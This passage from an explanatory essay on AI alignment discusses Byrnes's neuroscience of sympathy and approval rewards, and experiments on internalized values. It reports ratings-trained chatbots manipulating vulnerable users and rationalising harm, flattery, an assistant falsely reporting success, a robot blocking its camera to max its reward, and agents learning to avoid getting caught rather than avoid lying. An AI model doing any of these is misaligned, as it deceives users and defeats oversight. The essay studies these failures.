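The early goodbyes look like a habit learned from a flawed measure. A chatbot that wanted hearts from people would have little reason to keep saying goodbye to someone typing gibberish. But during training, the reward came from a model that predicted hearts, and that model may well have scored those replies highly. The goodbyes are therefore evidence against a desire for people's affection, but they don't rule out a desire for a high predicted score.

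GPT-4o's flattery is harder to classify because OpenAI published little about the model's reasoning. A general tendency to agree would explain it, even if the model had no plan to collect ratings.

The chatbots that targeted vulnerable users come closest to having an intrusive goal. They manipulated people in ways that produced the rewarded observation, and they chose whom to manipulate. Their harmful behaviour spread to other topics, and often to other kinds of conversation, which suggests they had learned something broader than a few fixed replies. But a rule such as "encourage people who seem dependent" could produce the same choices without a goal involving ratings. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became unstable and the chatbots did not become much more harmful.

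Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot write private reasoning before it replied. The chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when the scenario made this very hard to argue. It often seemed willing to deceive people for their own benefit, and only rarely gave an openly harmful motive. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that written reasoning may not show what drives a model's choices. If the reasoning is accurate, the chatbot had a distorted idea of care and wasn't trying to win approval. Researchers could check this with Højmark and colleagues' method, by giving two copies of the chatbot opposite beliefs about what vulnerable users reward.

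A user who is encouraged to take drugs is harmed equally in either case. The difference matters more when a system gains new abilities, because a desire for approval would give it a reason to use them. Pepper could only offer a hand and see whether anyone took it. The booking assistant had a tool that the user couldn't see, so it could falsely report success.

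## Human sympathy and approval as rewards computed from the senses

A mother whose son is away at camp can lie awake worrying about him, although she cannot see or hear him. Her brain can learn about him only through its senses, and it learns partly from rewards that it computes itself. If such rewards can lead people to care about someone out of sight, similar ones might lead a machine to do so too. This is the strongest case for expecting an observation-based reward to produce a protective goal.

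### What makes adults look after babies

In 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that an infant's large forehead and eyes and small nose, mouth and chin make adults more caring and less aggressive. Later experiments on this "baby schema" support him. According to *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces* (2018), the schema increases people's motivation to give care, whether or not they have children. *Stronger brain activation for own baby* (2022) notes that men and women will also make an extra effort to keep looking at a cute infant's face. Cries prompt care too, according to *Regional Brain Responses in Nulliparous Women to Emotional Infant Stimuli* (2012), in which Montoya, Landi and colleagues scanned 17 women without children while they heard the cries and saw the faces of unfamiliar babies.

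Brain scans suggest that these cues are rewarding. *Regional Brain Responses Are Biased Toward Infant Facial Expressions* (2016) reports that unfamiliar infants' faces activated a reward-related area more than carefully matched adult faces did. The review *Neural systems and hormones mediating attraction to infant and child faces* reports that damage to the nucleus accumbens, another reward-related area, weakens the effect of the baby schema. Parents' brains respond more strongly to their own baby than to other babies, and about equally to babies of their own and other ethnicities.

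Activity in a reward area of the brain doesn't show that people look after babies to get the reward. When researchers gave oxytocin, a hormone involved in attachment, to young women without children, it weakened their brains' response to infants' faces. This complicates the idea that oxytocin might encourage care by strengthening that response.

The common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. The cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' eggs out of the nest and begs with a call so rapid that it sounds like a whole brood. The warblers go on feeding it even when it is several times their size. They see and hear normally, and the chick really is hungry, but the cues that usually lead them to feed their own young now lead them to feed a cuckoo. Natural selection has in effect searched for signals that trigger this feeding, much as Hibbard's machine would search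 for whatever its recogniser scored highest.

These cues explain how an infant in front of an adult gets fed. The mother of the boy at camp needs a further explanation.

### From a face in view to a person in mind

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One learns during life, and the other, whose workings the genes largely specify, produces the rewards. The second part has no built-in idea of "my mother is in pain", because the first part learns that idea in its own private code. Byrnes offers a hypothesis about how the second part might read that code anyway.

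Suppose the care robot's resident winces as she stands up, and her daughter sees it.

1. Innate detectors in the daughter's brainstem respond to a human face or voice. They switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of another person".
2. For a fraction of a second, this signal turns her attention away from her own body. Any feeling that her brain represents at that moment therefore comes from her idea of her mother.
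3. A predictor that learned what pain is like from the daughter's own pains responds to that idea.
4. The innate part of her brain combines the predictor's output with the signal from the first step, treats the result as her mother's pain, and produces an unpleasant reward signal.

The predictor in the third step learns only while the daughter is attending to her own body. If it also learned while she watched her mother, it would soon stop responding to her mother's pain, because that pain doesn't hurt the daughter.

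Two other things affect the size and direction of the reward. Simplified, it is

reward = f × a × v

where v is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, f runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and a is how much the person matters to the observer, as measured by bodily arousal. With invented numbers, a mother's pain of −0.6 might give 1 × 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.48, and the same pain in a stranger on a bus 1 × 0.1 × (−0.6) = −0.06. In an enemy it would give a positive reward.

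The result also depends on whether the other person is thinking about the observer, so *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of reward.

| The other person is | Thinking about something else | Thinking about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| A friend | Sympathy reward: it feels good when they are happy and bad when they suffer | Approval reward: it feels good when they are pleased with the observer and bad when they aren't |
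| An enemy | Schadenfreude reward: it feels good when they suffer | Provocation reward: it feels good to pick a fight |

Byrnes thinks one circuit produces both sympathy and approval. Eye contact is one of its strongest triggers, and a person who makes eye contact with an observer is usually thinking about that observer. The observer's circuit therefore often fires when the other person's feelings are about the observer.

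Absent people can also trigger sympathy reward. Byrnes uses spiders to explain how. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one sitting behind you. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, you could feel better by closing your eyes, and you would learn to ignore spiders you couldn't see. Byrnes proposes that learned predictors feed into the reward itself, so that believing a spider is near produces a real punishment. In the same way, believing that a friend in another country is unhappy can feel bad. The parent rewarded for quiet had a reason to wear earplugs, but a parent with sympathy reward who believes the baby is hungry would still feel bad while wearing them.

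Sympathy reward is meant to explain why people want others to be happy, and much of why a principle such as "prevent suffering" seems right to them. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes uses approval reward to explain a wider range of behavior, including why people seek credit, avoid blame, want status and follow the norms of those they admire. Imagining a friend's approval brings a faint version of the same reward, and he guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He calls the result pride. It could explain how someone saves for a car for three months, since each deposit feels good immediately when the saver pictures friends being impressed.

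### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. The name comes from a school of psychology that refused to discuss thoughts and feelings. A non-behaviourist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking:

behaviourist reward = R(behaviour, world)

non-behaviourist reward = R(behaviour, world, thoughts)

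The care robot's reward for smiles on camera and a state-based reward for the resident's welfare are both behaviourist. A curiosity reward, which an agent earns for things that are new to it, is an example of a non-behaviourist reward.

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that a behaviourist reward can't separate a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. A perfect state-based reward would penalise every lie, but any reward that someone can compute in practice will miss some. He expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught. He says setting traps for it wouldn't change what it wants, just as a prisoner punished for failed escapes would still want to escape, and would leave if the guards were gone and there were an easy way out.

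Suppose the care robot has something like sympathy reward, and the resident has fallen while a photograph of her smiling covers the camera lens. A reward computed from the camera image would be at its maximum. Sympathy reward depends on the robot's idea of the resident, so if the robot knows she is on the floor, thinking about her feels bad whatever the camera shows. Planning to put up the photograph would also feel bad if the plan included leaving her there. Everitt and colleagues' belief-based rewards give similar protection. Approval reward would add some protection, because the robot could also imagine what she would think of being replaced by a picture.

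This protection has gaps. Innate face detectors respond to simple patterns, so a picture can set them off, and the robot has to be thinking about the woman for her fall to affect its reward. Byrnes also admits that he hasn't explained exactly how his argument against behaviourist rewards fails for non-behaviourist ones. The argument must still apply to some of them, since he thinks a curiosity reward makes an AI harder to align.

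### How much of this is established

The strongest evidence is the responses to infants' faces and voices, along with the observation that nearly all animals have innate ways of treating their own species. Some rats will free a trapped rat, but only if they are friendly towards it. This fits a friend-or-enemy setting, though Byrnes points out that his circuit isn't needed to explain it, since a freed rat might simply make a happy squeak that other rats find rewarding.

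He is less confident in the more specific parts of the theory. He considers the division of the brain into two parts "rock-solid" and is equally sure of the innate detectors and the predictors. He feels good about the idea that a brief loss of attention to one's own body makes room for another person's feelings. He calls the circuit for sympathy and approval speculative, and oversimplified at best. To his knowledge, nobody has found the neurons that would mark someone as friend or enemy.

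He still defends the hypothesis and posted a revised version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, in May 2026. But he has changed his mind about related matters. In June he wrote in a note added to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier essay on social feelings, that very little of it was still worth reading.

Researchers disagree about how much of human social motivation is innate. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes that people inherit mechanisms specialised for norms, and proposes that cultural evolution explains norms better. This objection only partly applies to Byrnes's theory, because approval reward isn't specialised for norms. It makes people follow whatever their friends and heroes admire, such as being honest or wearing baggy jeans.

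Another objection, from a reader of *Social drives 2*, was that approval might explain why people obey a norm but not why anyone would start punishing others for breaking one, since punishment wins approval only where people already take it as a sign of good values. Byrnes replied that punishment could start with ordinary conflicts. If one sister wants pizza, the other wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one, each is making the other's evening worse and may come to treat her as an enemy. Onlookers learn that anger at someone signals dislike of what that person is doing, and can then use anger to show which side they are on. The reader found this plausible but asked how a brain decides who is a friend.

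### A reward that outlasts the caregiver

Nobody has built Byrnes's circuit into a machine, but researchers have simulated a simpler way for a social reward to persist without its source. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) trained agents to reach a green square in a small grid with obstacles. Each step forward lost the agent 0.045 points, and a simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 points whenever it reached the square.

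After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, and the agent soon stopped reaching the square. If the trip takes four steps forward, the agent earns 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 points with the caregiver there and loses 0.18 after the caregiver has left, so an agent that keeps learning will learn to stay where it is.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the agent a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the agent's situation and action. The agent's total reward was

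U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

Here Rₑ is the cost of moving, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of that reward. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. With this internal reward, the agent kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

The agent could also learn new things without the caregiver. Agents trained with one obstacle moved to grids with five obstacles and no caregiver. Those that kept learning from the internal reward did significantly better than agents whose learning had stopped, and did not differ significantly from agents that still received the caregiver's real reward. This may be because the second network has an easier task, since it only has to judge one action at a time, while the agent has to get a series of actions right.

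In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the square. A boulder blocked that player's way, and only the agent could move it. The agent kept clearing the path after the caregiver had gone. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the warm glow people get from helping.

The internal reward became unreliable when the network was trained on too little data. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained a network on a twelfth of the usual amount. After the caregiver had left, the agent's internal reward rose while the number of squares it reached fell, because it had found loops that the network scored highly. In their tests, each doubling of the data cut the network's error about tenfold. If that rate held across the whole range, using a twelfth of the data would make the error nearly 4,000 times larger.

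More data wouldn't fix every mistake. If the caregiver had rewarded the agent for moving the boulder, which is a natural moment to praise a helper, the agent would have learned that moving boulders was the goal. It would need a way to tell praise for a useful step from praise for the result the caregiver wants.

The helping agent pursues a very simple protective goal in a world where nothing is hidden, so it always sees the other player and can't block its own view. Its internal reward is behaviourist in Byrnes's sense, because the network scores situations and actions, not the agent's thoughts. The experiment shows that a learned reward can outlast the person who gave it, but it doesn't test concern for someone out of sight.

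### Looking away and other failures

If thinking about a suffering person feels bad, people can relieve the feeling by helping or by no longer thinking about them. The resident's daughter might visit more often as her mother grows frail, or she might find the visits so painful that she stops coming. She can avoid the feeling without a photograph, by thinking about something else.

*Social drives 1* lists other ways people switch off sympathy. They can see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant, or as less than a person, or they can persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine. Because sympathy hurts, people have a motive to do all of these, and Byrnes thinks this is one source of dehumanisation. He finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a friend in pain. He suggests several reasons, including love, anxiety that holds the attention, and the pleasant thought of being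 seen as compassionate.

Making sympathy stronger may not help, because people who find suffering more unpleasant to see may avoid it instead of relieving it. Byrnes compares this to litter in a park. People may pick up a single wrapper that spoils the view, but if someone has emptied a whole skip on the grass, they sit somewhere else.

Sympathy can also reach too far or favour the wrong person. People feel for teddy bears, and Byrnes thinks Google engineer Blake Lemoine made the same mistake about the chatbot LaMDA. Someone who strongly wants to comfort one person can harm another, or make the same person worse off later. People can also exploit sympathy by faking distress.

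Sympathy leads to paternalism even when it accurately reflects how the other person feels. Someone who cares only about how people feel has a reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to connect the friend to a machine that simulates a happy life. Byrnes counts lobotomies as a historical case. He thinks approval reward is the main reason people resist such ideas and respect other people's wishes, since the friend would object and others would be appalled.

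The same reward also encourages people to hide problems, claim credit and tell others what they want to hear. Powerful people enjoy the company of flatterers, and others are keener to flatter them because they are important. The chatbots that learned from users' ratings developed some of the same faults, even though they have no such circuit.

Approval reward still has some effect when nobody is watching. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where you can feel uneasy even if you're certain the spider can't get out. He expects the effect to be weak in some situations. He also thinks both rewards hardly operate in sociopaths, because other people cause so little arousal in them. Sonne and Gash (2018) report that emotional processing is muted in psychopaths and enhanced in unusually altruistic people, which fits his account but doesn't test it.

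### Could anyone build this into a machine?

Byrnes writes in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) that a reinforcement learning agent won't have approval reward unless its programmers put it there, and that nobody knows how to do this. If someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, he expects the robot would learn to want people to notice it following them. Language models, by contrast, show some of the effects of approval reward because they learned from human writing. Byrnes takes no side on whether this will last as they become more capable.

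*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) considers what it would take to build the rewards into a future AI that learns much as a brain does. LeCun had proposed social drives without giving code for them, and Byrnes tries to identify the missing parts. The AI would need concepts of human feelings that its reward function could locate and read. Programmers might look for these concepts inside a network trained on a lot of video, but they have no complete account of human emotions to guide the search. The AI would also have to use the concepts whenever it thought about a person, and existing software for detecting faces and speech could help. Video might be enough to teach the AI sympathy, but approval would require talking with real people, since nobody in a recording is reacting to the AI.

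He would leave out the two rewards for treating people as enemies, if possible. An AI that had never felt anything like anger might be unable to recognise it in others, so he allows that it may need a little.

Sympathy reward alone would produce the kind of AI that straps everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Approval reward is supposed to prevent this, but Byrnes worries about how well it would work. The AI might care about the wrong things, such as teddy bears, or fail to see people as worth caring about. It might behave well only because of a slight chance of getting caught, which would vanish once it was far more powerful than anyone who could catch it. Or, because it wants people to be blissful, it might slowly nudge social norms until nobody objected to the drip.

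He argues both sides of the last two worries at length. Against the first, he says that he fears being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public. He concludes that his honesty comes more from pride than from fear of disapproval. Against the second, he argues that some strength of sympathy must lie between having no effect and overriding everything else, though he doesn't know what it is.

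So Byrnes would like the AI to take pride in the right things. A person might become a proud wine expert because their friends admire wine experts, or because they love wine and come to admire others who do. Byrnes distrusts the first route for an AI, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest and wins the same approval. He prefers the second route, in which an AI that hated being confused might come to admire clear thinking, and then take pride in telling people the truth. It could study how to protect the world from more dangerous AIs and explain the options to people. He says of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but it is still his favourite because every other plan he can think of seems worse.

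Two dilemmas make him doubtful. The first, which his essay on shaping desires also discusses, is whether to keep updating what the AI wants or stop early. The second is whether its values should be able to change. If they can, they might drift anywhere, but fixed values would prevent moral progress and might fail if the world changes. If he has to choose, he mostly favours continued change, because people already live that way.

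He used to think that stopping the updates early would make an AI less ruthless, but now says that this alone produces things like phobias and caution. He thinks it matters more that the reward refers to the right thing, such as the belief that others are happy.

One reader of the 2026 essay suggested that an AI's concern might fade with distance, so that it protected one nation at the expense of the rest. The reader also doubted that designers could keep the friendly half of the circuit and discard the hostile half, since whatever makes an agent see allies probably makes it see adversaries too. A care robot with both halves might protect the resident from a nephew who shouts at her, and also enjoy seeing him hurt.

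Another reader proposed making AIs risk-averse instead of copying human drives. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world, whatever its other goals. Byrnes replied that the payment would reward pleasing advice as readily as honest advice, and that it would matter little to an AI that could earn its own money. The reader answered that such an AI would not become more willing to take risks as it got richer, and the two did not reach agreement.
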